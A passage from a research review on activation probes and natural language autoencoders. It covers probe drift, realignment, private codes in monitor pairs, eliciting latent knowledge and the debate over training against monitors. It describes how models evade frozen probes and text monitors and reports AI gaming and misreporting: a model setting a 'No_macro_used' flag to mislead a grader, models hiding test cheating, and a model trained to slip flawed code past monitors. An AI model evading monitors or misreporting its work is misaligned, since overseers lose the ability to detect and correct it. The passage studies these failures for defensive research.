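The same paper shows that the problem can occur in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained student networks to copy a teacher's predictions on images with labeled attributes. Students trained to minimize KL largely lost the teacher's linear separation between attributes, while students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved it much better. Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights, so it may rearrange the activations less. The proofs cover only the last layer, while most monitors read earlier ones, where a change can leave the output almost the same if later layers compensate for it or don't use it.

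The low KL that Obeso and colleagues measured is evidence that activations can change without much effect on the output. Their adapters produced most of the detection gain by changing what a linear probe could read, at a KL of only 0.0046. Training with the opposite aim might make activations harder to read at a similarly low KL. In Libon and colleagues' runs with frozen probes, the activations shifted enough to evade the probe while capability scores stayed roughly constant, even though every training step included a KL penalty.

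## Audits after training: stale probes and private codes

A probe can stop working even if nobody trained the model to evade it. Developers often fine-tune or compress a model after fitting its probes, and either change can alter how the model represents information internally. A monitor made of two networks trained together can also fail because the networks may develop shared meanings that outsiders don't know. An auditor has to distinguish these failures from evasion because each needs a different remedy.

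### Probes that go out of date

Dingeto measured drift in small models like those in his story experiment. He fitted probes to a model that was still training, then let the training continue. Within 1,500 further steps, the old probes were close to chance in all three runs. The information was still there, though. He ran the same texts through the old and new versions of the model and fitted an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant, to predict each old activation from the new one:

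$$x_{\text{old}} \approx A\,x_{\text{new}} + c.$$

Fitting the map took about 7,000 pairs of activations and no labels. The old probes recovered their original performance on the mapped activations in all nine cases he tested, some of which paired models trained from different random seeds.

The repair adds almost nothing to the cost of running the probe. An old probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$ gives a mapped activation the score

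$$w\cdot(Ax_{\text{new}} + c) + b = (A^{\top}w)\cdot x_{\text{new}} + (w\cdot c + b),$$

which is just another linear probe with different weights. Realignment can therefore succeed only if some linear probe on the new activations would have worked too, so its success proves that the information is still linearly readable. To fit the map, an operator does need to have kept a copy of the old model.

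The same kind of drift occurs in larger models but is milder. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts that were unsafe rather than merely alarming. Duan then froze the probes and updated the models in up to twelve ways. Some updates quantized the model, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory, and the rest trained low-rank adapters.

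| Update | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 1.9% of cases | 0% |
| Adapter kept separate | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Adapter merged into the weights | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| Adapter trained on a quantized model | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The damage was probably milder than in Dingeto's models because a low-rank adapter changes a finished model much less than continued training changes a tiny one. It also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, probes for personal information dropped by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for unsafe prompts. Fine-tuning the models on safety data, which changes when they refuse, mostly left the unsafe-prompt probe intact, so changing a behavior doesn't necessarily break the probe for it.

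AUROC again understated the loss. For the high-stakes probe, median AUROC fell by 0.014, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by nearly 12 percentage points.

In a sample of 42 cases, newly fitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also tried realignment without labels on 216 cases. It repaired all 111 that needed it, where repair meant recovering half the lost AUROC or exceeding 0.70. That standard is fairly lenient, so the averages are more convincing. The probe for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on real correspondence between the two models.

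Operators can also predict some of these failures before they update a model. Duan trained a predictor on features such as the probe's layer and its original accuracy. Checking the 30% of cases it ranked riskiest found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than choosing cases by simpler methods.

Another approach is to build a probe that is less sensitive to drift. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a few hundred fixed example texts, and train the probe on those angles. After an update, the operator runs the example texts through the new model and keeps the same probe. Rotating the whole activation space doesn't change these angles. But when Dingeto tried different kinds of map, rotation alone recovered only about half of what his probes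 had lost, so angles can't be a complete solution.

Bakker and Louizos report that their probes survive updates better than standard ones and can also transfer between unrelated models, keeping on average at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC. Some losses were large, however. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.73 when the probe was moved to another model.

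### When trained-in readability fades

Realignment can't help if the information is gone. Dingeto removed the heads from the Pythia-160M model he had trained to keep 64 words readable, then fine-tuned it on ordinary web text. He fitted new probes at each checkpoint, so outdated probes can't explain the result.

| Steps without heads | Whether a word occurred, AUROC | Which word was eight tokens back, accuracy |
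|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98–0.99 | 99% |
| 250 | 0.83–0.85 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.81–0.82 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 0.79–0.81 | 17% |
| Model never trained with heads, after 2,000 | 0.77–0.79 | 14% |

Most of the benefit had disappeared after 250 steps. It faded just as much on new text from the original training distribution, so the change of subject matter didn't cause the loss. Words the heads had never covered stayed about as readable as before.

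The likely reason is that the stored facts barely affected the model's behavior, so the text-prediction loss did little to preserve them. The properties that Duan monitored had become readable without special training, and they survived fine-tuning much better. A developer who trains a model to be readable and then fine-tunes it for deployment therefore has to test the final version. Restoring the readability afterward would also be slow, because after 400 steps of the original training with the heads, the model could still barely identify the earlier word.

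### Telling a stale probe from an evaded one

Fresh probes can't distinguish drift from evasion, because they worked both after the ordinary updates in Duan's study and after Libon and colleagues trained models against a frozen probe. A drop in a probe's AUROC is also weak evidence of evasion, since more than 40% of Duan's probes lost at least 0.05 after fine-tuning without a monitor.

Realignment can reveal more if the auditor fits the map only on ordinary text. If drift has rotated the whole activation space, the map will undo the rotation, and the old probe will work again on deceptive text. If training has instead lowered the probe's score by 3 on deceptive text and left everything else alone, the map will change almost nothing, and the old probe will still fail. If the auditor also fitted the map on deceptive text, it might learn to add the 3 back, which would hide the difference between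 the two cases.

This test can miss evasion or report it where there is none. In Libon and colleagues' runs, harmful and harmless answers shifted together, so a map fitted on harmless answers might undo the evasion as well as the drift. Ordinary fine-tuning on a narrow subject could also change only the texts that the monitor is meant to flag, which would look like evasion.

Spare probes provide a second check. Before training, the developer can fit several probes for the same property and use only one in the loss. If that probe fails much more than the spares, the penalty is the likely cause. If all the probes fail equally, the result is ambiguous, because a model that learns to evade one probe can also evade the others. Wong and colleagues saw evasion spread this way between monitors that read text.

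The best evidence is still the control run described earlier, which leaves the monitor out of the loss. The developer also has to disclose whether the monitor influenced training in any other way, such as by filtering the data or choosing the checkpoint. Duan's benchmark has no condition that trains a model against the monitor, so it doesn't measure how often these tests would give the right answer.

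### Monitors that write descriptions

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders translate activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build each autoencoder's two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, from copies of the model under study. The original model stays frozen. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, reads those paragraphs and outputs a vector.

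Untrained, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as a token. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the texts behind the activations. Reinforcement learning then improves the verbalizer, while the reconstructor learns from its latest descriptions. If $h$ is an activation, $\hat h$ its reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation, the usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

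$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}.$$

The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Anthropic's pairs start at about 0.3 to 0.4 and reach 0.6 to 0.8. A description can score well without being true or even readable, but a KL penalty and the initial training on summaries keep it close to ordinary English.

The descriptions have nevertheless helped auditors find real problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before any appeared in the answer, which suggested the model had guessed the user's native language. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to and set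 a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions called this a way to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about grading.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured how often the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced the suspicion. The descriptions flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. These results support using the rate to compare evaluations, but not to estimate how often the model believes it is in a test.

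In a more demanding trial, AI agents investigated the deliberately misaligned model mentioned earlier, which exploits supposed flaws in its reward. Agents with the descriptions could identify the cause without seeing any training data. But when agents could search the pretraining documents that described the flaws, searching alone worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

### How far to trust a description

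Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes, because the details are often wrong. For a text about Korean history, a description might name a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims that recur at several neighboring tokens are more often true. Deleting a true claim also tends to hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to check individual claims. The researchers also warn that because the verbalizer is a full language model, it might infer things the activation doesn't contain.

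The problem is worse in the pairs that Anthropic released for open models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the claims in these pairs' descriptions. Unsupported claims aren't necessarily false, and the descriptions were still informative, since a language model that read only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained new pairs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found that their rate stayed roughly flat.

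Better reconstruction doesn't always make the descriptions more useful to auditors. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested pairs for Qwen3-8B throughout training. Every test score improved at first, but the descriptions later became less informative about how the model solved math problems and when a book was written, even as reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims in a short final stage made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

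### Which claims the reconstruction depends on

Dingeto audited the released pair for Qwen2.5-7B one claim at a time. He had a language model change a single claim in a description, such as a name, and leave the rest alone. If $r(z)$ is the reconstruction score for description $z$, and $z'$ is the description with claim $c$ changed, the claim's effect is

$$\Delta r(c) = r(z) - r(z').$$

A score of 0 is the match with an unrelated activation, and 1 is a perfect match. The original descriptions scored 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims had an effect above 0.05. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 raised the share to 4.2%.

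The edits have to be very precise. An earlier editing model often also rewrote the surrounding text, which made about seven times as many claims appear to matter. The audit also misses some claims that do matter, so 2% is a lower bound. In a related check, when the activations encoded a topic, the reconstruction score detected it only 28% of the time. If the audit were equally insensitive, the true share of claims that matter would still be only about 7.5%.

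The score mainly reflects the general subject. Paraphrasing a description preserved 89% of the score, but masking its content words left only 4%. If an activation encodes little more than "Korean royal history," the reconstructor will produce nearly the same vector whichever king the description names. Linear probes support this explanation, since they recovered specific facts from single activations about a third as well as the general subject. Much of the detail was probably never in the activation, and the verbalizer made it up.

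The audit shows that a good reconstruction score is almost no evidence that any particular claim is true, but it doesn't show that 98% of the claims are false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the same point in principle, arguing that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

### Private codes

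The reconstruction can also depend on a false claim. In one of Dingeto's synthetic stories, where the truth is known exactly, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The description put her in a market with a mirror and scored 0.94. Replacing either "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1, so the reconstructor was relying on both false words. It relied even more on the claim that Mia would go on to paint, although the activation came from a point before the story mentioned any activity.

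Dingeto calls such wording a private code. It appeared in all five of his standard training runs, though none rewarded secrecy. For the affected details, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

The training objective can't prevent this, as Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Let $V$ be the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor and $\pi$ any reversible relabeling of texts, such as exchanging "forest" and "market" everywhere. If the verbalizer applies the relabeling and the reconstructor undoes it, then

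$$R\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(V(h)))\big) = R(V(h)).$$

The reconstruction is identical, but a person reading the description is now wrong about where the story takes place.

To expose the codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the pair's descriptions. For the coded details, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the drop wasn't simply due to a worse reconstructor. The result held when he trained the replacement on differently phrased descriptions.

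No codes appeared in any of the five runs on models trained with RECAP, his method for keeping chosen facts readable. On Pythia-160M at the 0.02 threshold, RECAP only narrowed the gap between the share of named words that the reconstruction depended on and the share that had occurred, from 42 to 33 percentage points.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden messages in Anthropic's pairs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order, but weaker evidence against codes like those in the stories. If "market" stands for "forest," the code can survive both a faithful paraphrase, which keeps "market," and a French translation, which changes it to "marché."

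One way to test for this second kind of code is to swap the reconstructor. Denamganaï tried this on two of the released pairs, using one true account of a conversation and up to eight versions with one or two false details. The reconstructor turned the verbalizer's description and each account into vectors, and the accounts were ranked by how close they were to the description. For Qwen, another model's reconstructor did as well as the original, so there was no sign of a code. For Gemma, the original reconstructor did better on the accounts as first written but worse when the true one was paraphrased, and Denamganaï couldn't explain the reversal.

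Both pairs did badly even with their original partners, so private codes can't be the main reason these descriptions are unreliable. A language model that read the Qwen descriptions closed only 12% of the gap between its score with an unrelated description and a perfect score. With the Gemma descriptions it closed 26%, and with the conversation itself it closed nearly all of the gap. The descriptions were usually enough to identify which conversation an activation came from, but not to tell which details were true.

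An auditor who has the conversation can check those details directly. The descriptions would be more valuable for facts about the model's own processing, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused its answer. Denamganaï found that a linear probe could recover this from both models' activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. In a similar test on Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing saw no improvement after the first 100 training steps and suggest that the activations may hold little information of this kind. The probe results make that explanation less likely for the two models Denamganaï studied, where an auditor with labeled examples would learn more from a linear probe than from the descriptions.

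## Proposals for keeping a co-trained monitor honest

Developers who train a monitor together with its model need a way to tell whether the monitor is still accurate. Researchers have proposed six main safeguards: true labels from outside the model, fresh and held-out probes, independent evaluators, frozen copies, other kinds of monitor kept out of training, and recalibration. Most have some experimental support, but none covers every failure, and recalibration can hide evidence of evasion.

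### True labels from outside the model

A monitor needs a target that neither it nor the model can change. If training rewards a score that the system produces about itself, the score can rise without any gain in accuracy. This happened when Dingeto tried to make a verbalizer's descriptions more reliable by rewarding clauses that the reconstruction depended on. The reward rose with both training methods he tried, but a separate audit of individual claims found no improvement. The verbalizer had mostly merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the reward counted. His RECAP heads avoided the problem because their labels came from the text itself.

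Labels like these exist only for facts that someone can check. For deception, people often supply the labels, so the training target includes their mistakes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the hardest version of this problem, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, even though the video doesn't show it. The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

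The developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer. That training could produce either of two very different reporters. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both give the same answers whenever people are right, so the training loss can't distinguish them. They disagree when the tampering is too sophisticated for people to notice, which is when the developers most need the answer.

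Labeling errors give the human simulator a lower training loss than the direct translator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 10 wrong, and each reporter gives every answer with 99% confidence. An answer that matches the label adds 0.01 nats to the loss, and one that doesn't adds 4.6. The human simulator reproduces the 10 mistakes and has a total loss of about 10 nats, while the direct translator answers those cases correctly and has a total loss of about 56.

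A deception probe could have the same problem. Language models learn from human writing, so they probably represent what people would believe as well as what is true. If reviewers labeled the training examples, a probe for what reviewers would believe will fit the labels at least as well as a probe for the truth. Joint training could then make the reviewers' likely opinion the easiest thing to read from the model's internals, and a fresh probe fitted on the same labels would find that opinion too.

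The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, also considered training rules that would favor the direct translator. For example, two situations may look identical on camera although the diamond is safe in only one. A direct translator would answer differently in the two situations, while a human simulator would answer the same way, so developers might reward reporters whose answers vary more. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that earns this reward by randomizing its behavior.

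ARC was looking for methods that work even in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues argue only that nobody can rule out training producing a human simulator, not that it usually would. They find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, because translating what the predictor already represents may be the most natural way to answer.

Developers can partly test whether a monitor has learned the truth or just the reviewers' opinion by building cases where they know the truth but reviewers would get it wrong. A monitor that is right on 95% of ordinary cases but only 10% of these has probably learned the reviewers' opinion. A high score on these cases is less conclusive, because developers can only build deceptions they can think of.

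### Fresh probes, held-out probes and independent evaluators

Even with correct labels, a monitor and a model can adapt to each other in ways that don't help any other reader of the model's internals. Fresh probes can reveal this, and they exposed the shortcut in Dingeto's run with 512 words. Held-out probes, which the developer fits beforehand and doesn't use during training, show whether the model's original encoding has changed.

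These checks help most when the probes differ from the one used in training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a comparison of about 2,000 probes in which the choice of contrasting system prompts used for fitting accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. A developer would therefore do better to vary the prompts, since fitting more probes on the same ones is likely to add little independence. Some prompts will produce poor probes, so the developer also has to test each probe on the original model.

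Probes fitted on other data can fail even when the model is under no pressure to evade them. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, models learned to pass coding tests by writing the expected answers into their programs. The AUROC of general deception probes on this cheating fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, even when training included no probe penalty. Refitting the general probes after training didn't help. The models may have come to represent the shortcut as honest, since the share of responses that endorsed it rose from 10–40% to 45–65%. A new probe fitted on the coding task still detected the cheating perfectly, but it needed labeled examples of the shortcut, which a developer who hasn't discovered the shortcut won't have.

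An audit that reports only the best layer would miss a loss of readability at other layers. When Libon and colleagues refitted probes from scratch after every step, harmfulness became harder to read at some later layers but stayed about as readable as before at the best layer.

For monitors that write descriptions, a developer can replace the reconstructor with an independent one, as Dingeto did to expose private codes. The drop in the reconstruction score measures how much the original monitor and reconstructor rely on their own conventions. The drop was 0.17 to 0.38 for his standard pairs and about 0.003 for pairs trained on RECAP models.

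A small drop doesn't prove that the descriptions are accurate. The Qwen pair that Denamganaï tested showed no sign of a private code, but its descriptions were a poor guide to which details of a conversation were true.

### Frozen copies and recalibration

A reward probe that reads a frozen copy of the original model, as in Prasad and colleagues' work, is unaffected by changes in the trained model's activations. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* reports that this method has kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. The wording of an answer can still mislead the probe. The frozen copy also lacks whatever the trained model has learned since, and it can't access what that model computes but doesn't write down. The probe can protect a reward, but it is a poor substitute for monitoring the deployed model. It also can't replace training for detectability,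 which changes the model that the monitor reads.

A monitor that reads the current model needs recalibration after each update. Sometimes only the threshold is out of date. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe to detect whether a model could derive the answer to a question from its prompt, with a score above zero meaning it could. Across ten reinforcement learning runs, final average scores were +22 to +27 for questions with derivable answers and +2 to +13 for the others. The probe still ranked the questions well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but the average score for questions without derivable answers was now above the original threshold. Raising the threshold would fix much of this.

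Refitting the whole probe doesn't always fully restore its performance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A probe fitted on the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while one refitted at every checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting prevented only about half of the drop.

Recalibration can also hide evasion. If a model's activations shift so that a probe no longer flags deception, recalibrating the probe restores its accuracy and removes the evidence of the shift. Operators should therefore run the old probe and record its performance before recalibrating it.

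### Keeping some monitors as a test set

Another proposal is to use some monitors in training and reserve others for testing the finished model. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (CoT is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out) explains the benefit with an example from Matt MacDermott. Suppose only 10% of a developer's ideas for training produce aligned models. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but training can easily produce misaligned models that pass. If the developer adds the test to the training loss, nearly every model passes, but still only 10% are aligned.

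Suppose the developer instead leaves the test out of training and discards every model that fails it. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so half of the remaining models are aligned. A second test of the same quality would raise this to 90% if the two tests made independent mistakes, but it wouldn't help if both passed the same misaligned models.

Goodfire suggests choosing different tools for training and testing according to how much compute they use. Training tools run at every step, so they must use little compute, while a test before deployment runs once and can be slow and thorough. For example, developers could train with sparse autoencoders and test with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent information,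 which limits their independence. It is more optimistic about oracles because they can interpret a wider range of representations.

Current oracles may not be accurate enough for this role. Denamganaï tested how well a language-model judge could pick out the true account of a conversation. Giving the judge an oracle's answer to one general question closed only 19% of the gap between its score with unrelated evidence and a perfect score. A more specific question might have worked better.

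Using several monitors during training may also make evasion harder. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws into code without alerting a monitor. The model's reasoning helped it succeed against a single monitor, whether that monitor read only the code or both the code and the reasoning. When training used both monitors, the model could no longer use its reasoning to raise its success rate without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one older model and monitors that read text.

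A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. When developers change their training because of a held-out monitor's result, they start to select for models that pass it. If each flawed model has an independent 5% chance of passing, a developer who tries ten flawed versions has about a 40% chance of getting at least one that passes.

### The dispute over training on internals

*The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025) argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on interpretability tools, and should save those tools for detecting when the model misbehaves.

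Nanda, who defends research on training with internals, accepts that penalizing what a detector flags rewards better hiding as well as better behavior. But he points out that all training optimizes some imperfect measure of good behavior. Training on outputs, for example, can reward answers that only look good. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals, and thinks the choice should depend on how each works in practice.

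Mowshowitz also expects that enough training will eventually lead to the hidden misbehavior. His main evidence is an OpenAI experiment that penalized signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning. The penalty helped at first, but with more training the model cheated without mentioning it. This happened in realistic coding tasks, so the danger is real, but the setup made hiding unusually easy. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses a comment by Josh Levy, who notes that the monitor read the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model could keep cheating as long as it stopped writing about it. Experiments with activation probes have produced both honesty and evasion, so Mowshowitz's premise holds only under some conditions.

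Another objection to a complete ban, from Nanda, is that interpretability isn't a single technique, so losing one tool needn't mean losing the others. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes or activation oracles may still work. The evidence on probes mostly supports him, because newly trained probes still worked after models had evaded a frozen one. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, models that evaded one monitor also evaded others, but those monitors read text rather than the models' internals.

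The last premise is that these tools are more useful for auditing than for training. Nanda doubted this in February 2026, when he wrote that he trusted no existing lie detector and that only probes for misuse had proved important. He thinks training on internals might teach things that are hard to specify from outputs, such as doing the right thing for the right reason. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a comment by Bronson Schoen, who worries that laboratories will use any profitable technique until someone shows that it causes evasion. This is a good reason to require a held-out monitor before using such a technique in a frontier model, and to test now, in small experiments, whether the technique causes evasion.

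Goodfire is more ambitious and wants to use interpretability to choose what a model learns from each example. For instance, ordinary training on math solutions written in the style of a pirate would teach a model both the math and the style. Goodfire breaks the training update into parts, labels them, and aims to keep only the math. Removing the direction that represents pirate speech doesn't work, because the model learns the style another way. Goodfire therefore tries to avoid methods that oppose what the model would learn from the data. Its essay reports that some methods have held up in its experiments so far, but doesn't explain how they work or give results that outsiders could check.

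### Does refitting make a model harder to probe?

Mowshowitz expects that updating a monitor during training will lead to essentially the same evasion as keeping it fixed. Nanda expects regular refitting to make the training more effective but to damage the model's readability. He thinks each refit adds pressure toward making the property unreadable by any probe, so continued training will eventually break probing. A commenter on his post replied that if a model's activations have so far shifted only in ways a new linear probe can follow, they may well continue to do so.

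Results from Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen went against both predictions. Refitted probes improved behavior far more than frozen ones, which is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's claim. Nanda was right that refitting would be more effective, but his prediction about readability was wrong, because fresh linear probes still worked.

That prediction could still prove correct in longer training. These runs lasted only 30 to 50 steps, and no reward favored harmful or dishonest answers, so changing the behavior was relatively easy. Readability also showed small signs of decline. For the Mistral model trained against an updated set of 16 probes, a fresh probe's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.91 on one set of answers, which the original model had written to the fine-tuning prompts. Each refit also used the same labeled texts as the original fit. The experiments are therefore better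 evidence that the trained model still represents harm in familiar text than that its own new answers remain readable.

Researchers could test Nanda's prediction properly by training a model for thousands of steps on a task that rewards misbehavior more than honesty. At regular intervals, they would fit new probes at fixed layers, using data that includes answers the model had just written. Comparison runs with a frozen probe and with no probe would show how much of any decline came from refitting.

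### Which objections apply to training for detectability

Mowshowitz's rule forbids all training on interpretability tools, which would include training for detectability. But his main reason doesn't apply to training for detectability, because there hiding a labeled case of deception increases the loss instead of lowering it.

The relation between the training goals also matters. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites a study by Kaufmann and colleagues of models that received one reward for their output and another for their written reasoning. Training made the reasoning less useful to monitors when the two rewards conflicted. The researchers predicted no effect when the rewards were unrelated and an improvement when they were aligned. If the same holds for activations, training for detectability should be fairly safe, because a model can usually do its task and still leave a readable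 signal. The goals could conflict if the signal took up capacity that the task needed.

Nanda's objection to refitting is also much weaker for joint training, which updates the probe constantly but rewards the model for making the labeled property easier to read. The model gets no such reward for unlabeled properties. In the role-playing experiment described earlier, training improved detection of one kind of deception, but the probe became worse at detecting others.

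The test-set argument applies in part. A probe trained with the model can't serve as an independent check on it, but probes and other monitors kept out of training still can. Training for detectability doesn't reward the model for evading them.

The problem with human labels applies fully here and may be worse, because training for detectability can teach the model to represent the labelers' judgments more clearly, while training against a monitor only uses what the monitor already measures. Better labels would reduce this problem, but new probes fitted on the old labels would not.

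These advantages depend on how developers use the monitor afterward. Suppose a developer makes deception readable, then penalizes flagged answers in later reinforcement learning. The model can earn more reward if the readable signal disappears. Dingeto's patching results suggest that such a signal may have little effect on behavior, so the model might lose it and behave almost the same. Choosing the checkpoint with the fewest flags applies similar but weaker pressure. Even fixing only the faulty training tasks that a monitor finds could favor misbehavior that it misses. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's researchers on this possibility, though they had found no evidence of it.

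### An evaluation plan for one monitor

A coding agent might sometimes report that tests passed when it never ran them. A developer could train a linear probe, together with low-rank adapters, to flag these false reports. The agent's command log usually shows whether the tests ran, so the developer can create most labels automatically, then check 200 of them by hand before relying on the rest. If all 200 are correct, the true error rate is probably below 1.5%.

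The developer splits the data by software project, so reports about the same code never appear in both training and testing. The sizes below are illustrative.

| Data | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training reports | 10,000 from 60 projects | Train the probe and adapters |
| Development reports | 2,000 from 10 other projects | Choose the layer, loss weights and threshold |
| Refitting reports | 3,000 from 10 other projects | Fit fresh probes after training |
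| Final test reports | 5,000 true and 500 false, from 20 other projects | Evaluate the chosen model once |
| Misleading logs | 300 cases with a known truth | Find out whether the probe follows the truth or a reviewer's likely opinion |
| Other deception | 1,000 examples of several kinds | Check whether other lies remain detectable |
| Ordinary requests | 2,000 | Measure KL divergence |

The test sets have to be large enough to measure recall at a 1% false-positive rate. With 5,000 true reports, that rate means about 50 false alarms, with a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points. With 500 false reports, a recall near 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a gain of less than about 5 points over another model could easily be noise.

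The misleading logs address the problem that Christiano and colleagues describe. In half of these cases, the log contains the word "passed" only because the test program prints it without testing anything. The agent has read the program's code, but a reviewer who reads only the log would believe that the tests passed. In the other half, the tests ran and the agent received the results, but the log that reviewers read is incomplete. With both kinds of case included, the probe can't do well by always giving the same answer. The developer keeps all these cases out of training.

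The developer trains three models with the detection loss and three without it, changing only the random seed within each group. All six receive the same data and the same number of training steps. The developer also fits an ordinary probe on the original model with the same labels. Comparing against this probe shows whether joint training helps enough to justify the extra work.

Four kinds of monitor stay out of the training loss:

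1. Linear probes fitted on the original model, using several prompt contrasts and layers. The developer runs them unchanged on the new models.
2. Fresh linear probes and a small neural network, fitted on the refitting reports after training.
3. A language model that reads the agent's report and command log.
4. An activation oracle run by a separate team, which sees the model only after the developer has chosen the final checkpoint.

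If the co-trained probe improves but the fresh linear probes don't, the gain probably depends on that probe and the model having adapted to each other. If the old probes get worse by the same amount in all six models, ordinary drift is probably the cause. If they get worse only in the jointly trained models, that suggests the detection loss is the cause. Fresh probes fitted on part of the data on other deception can then show whether those lies became harder to detect or are just represented along a different direction.

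The KL budget is an average of 0.005 nats per token, close to what Obeso and colleagues achieved with a strong penalty. The developer measures KL(new‖original) on the new model's answers to requests held out from the KL penalty's training data. The developer measures KL separately on the agent's commands, where one changed token can have serious effects, and reads the answers with the highest KL, because the average can hide them. A test of 2,000 requests has an 86% chance of including at least one request affected by a change that occurs once in 1,000 requests, but only an 18% chance if the change occurs once in 10,000.

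The developer also tests the agent's behavior without relying on the probe, by using verified records of which tests ran to count false reports on 1,000 new coding tasks. The detection loss doesn't reward honesty, so the jointly trained models should make about as many false reports as the models trained without it. If they make far fewer, the developer should find out why, since the agent might simply have stopped mentioning tests. The developer therefore also counts missing reports and completed tasks, and compares the quality of answers to general requests. Changing the activations along the probe's direction shows whether the agent's reports depend on what the probe measures. If they don't, the developer should trust the probe less in unfamiliar situations.

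Before training starts, the developer writes down what would count as success. A reasonable standard would be:

- Recall on the final test is at least 5 points higher than with the best probe on the models trained without the detection loss, at a false-positive rate of no more than 1%.
- The probe classifies at least 80% of each half of the misleading logs correctly.
- The best fresh probe's AUROC on each other kind of deception is no more than 0.02 lower than in the models trained without the detection loss.
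- The average KL stays within the budget, and the rates of false reports and completed tasks are no worse than in those models.

If the model fails, the next attempt needs new final test data, because the developer will have learned from the old set.

After each update, the developer runs the old probe unchanged and records its results, then realigns it or resets its threshold on development data. Refitting comes last because it needs new labels and can hide what went wrong. The developer does not use the probe's flags in any later training. If the developer later decides to penalize flagged reports, they have to restart the evaluation with new held-out monitors and compare the results with frozen-probe and no-probe runs.
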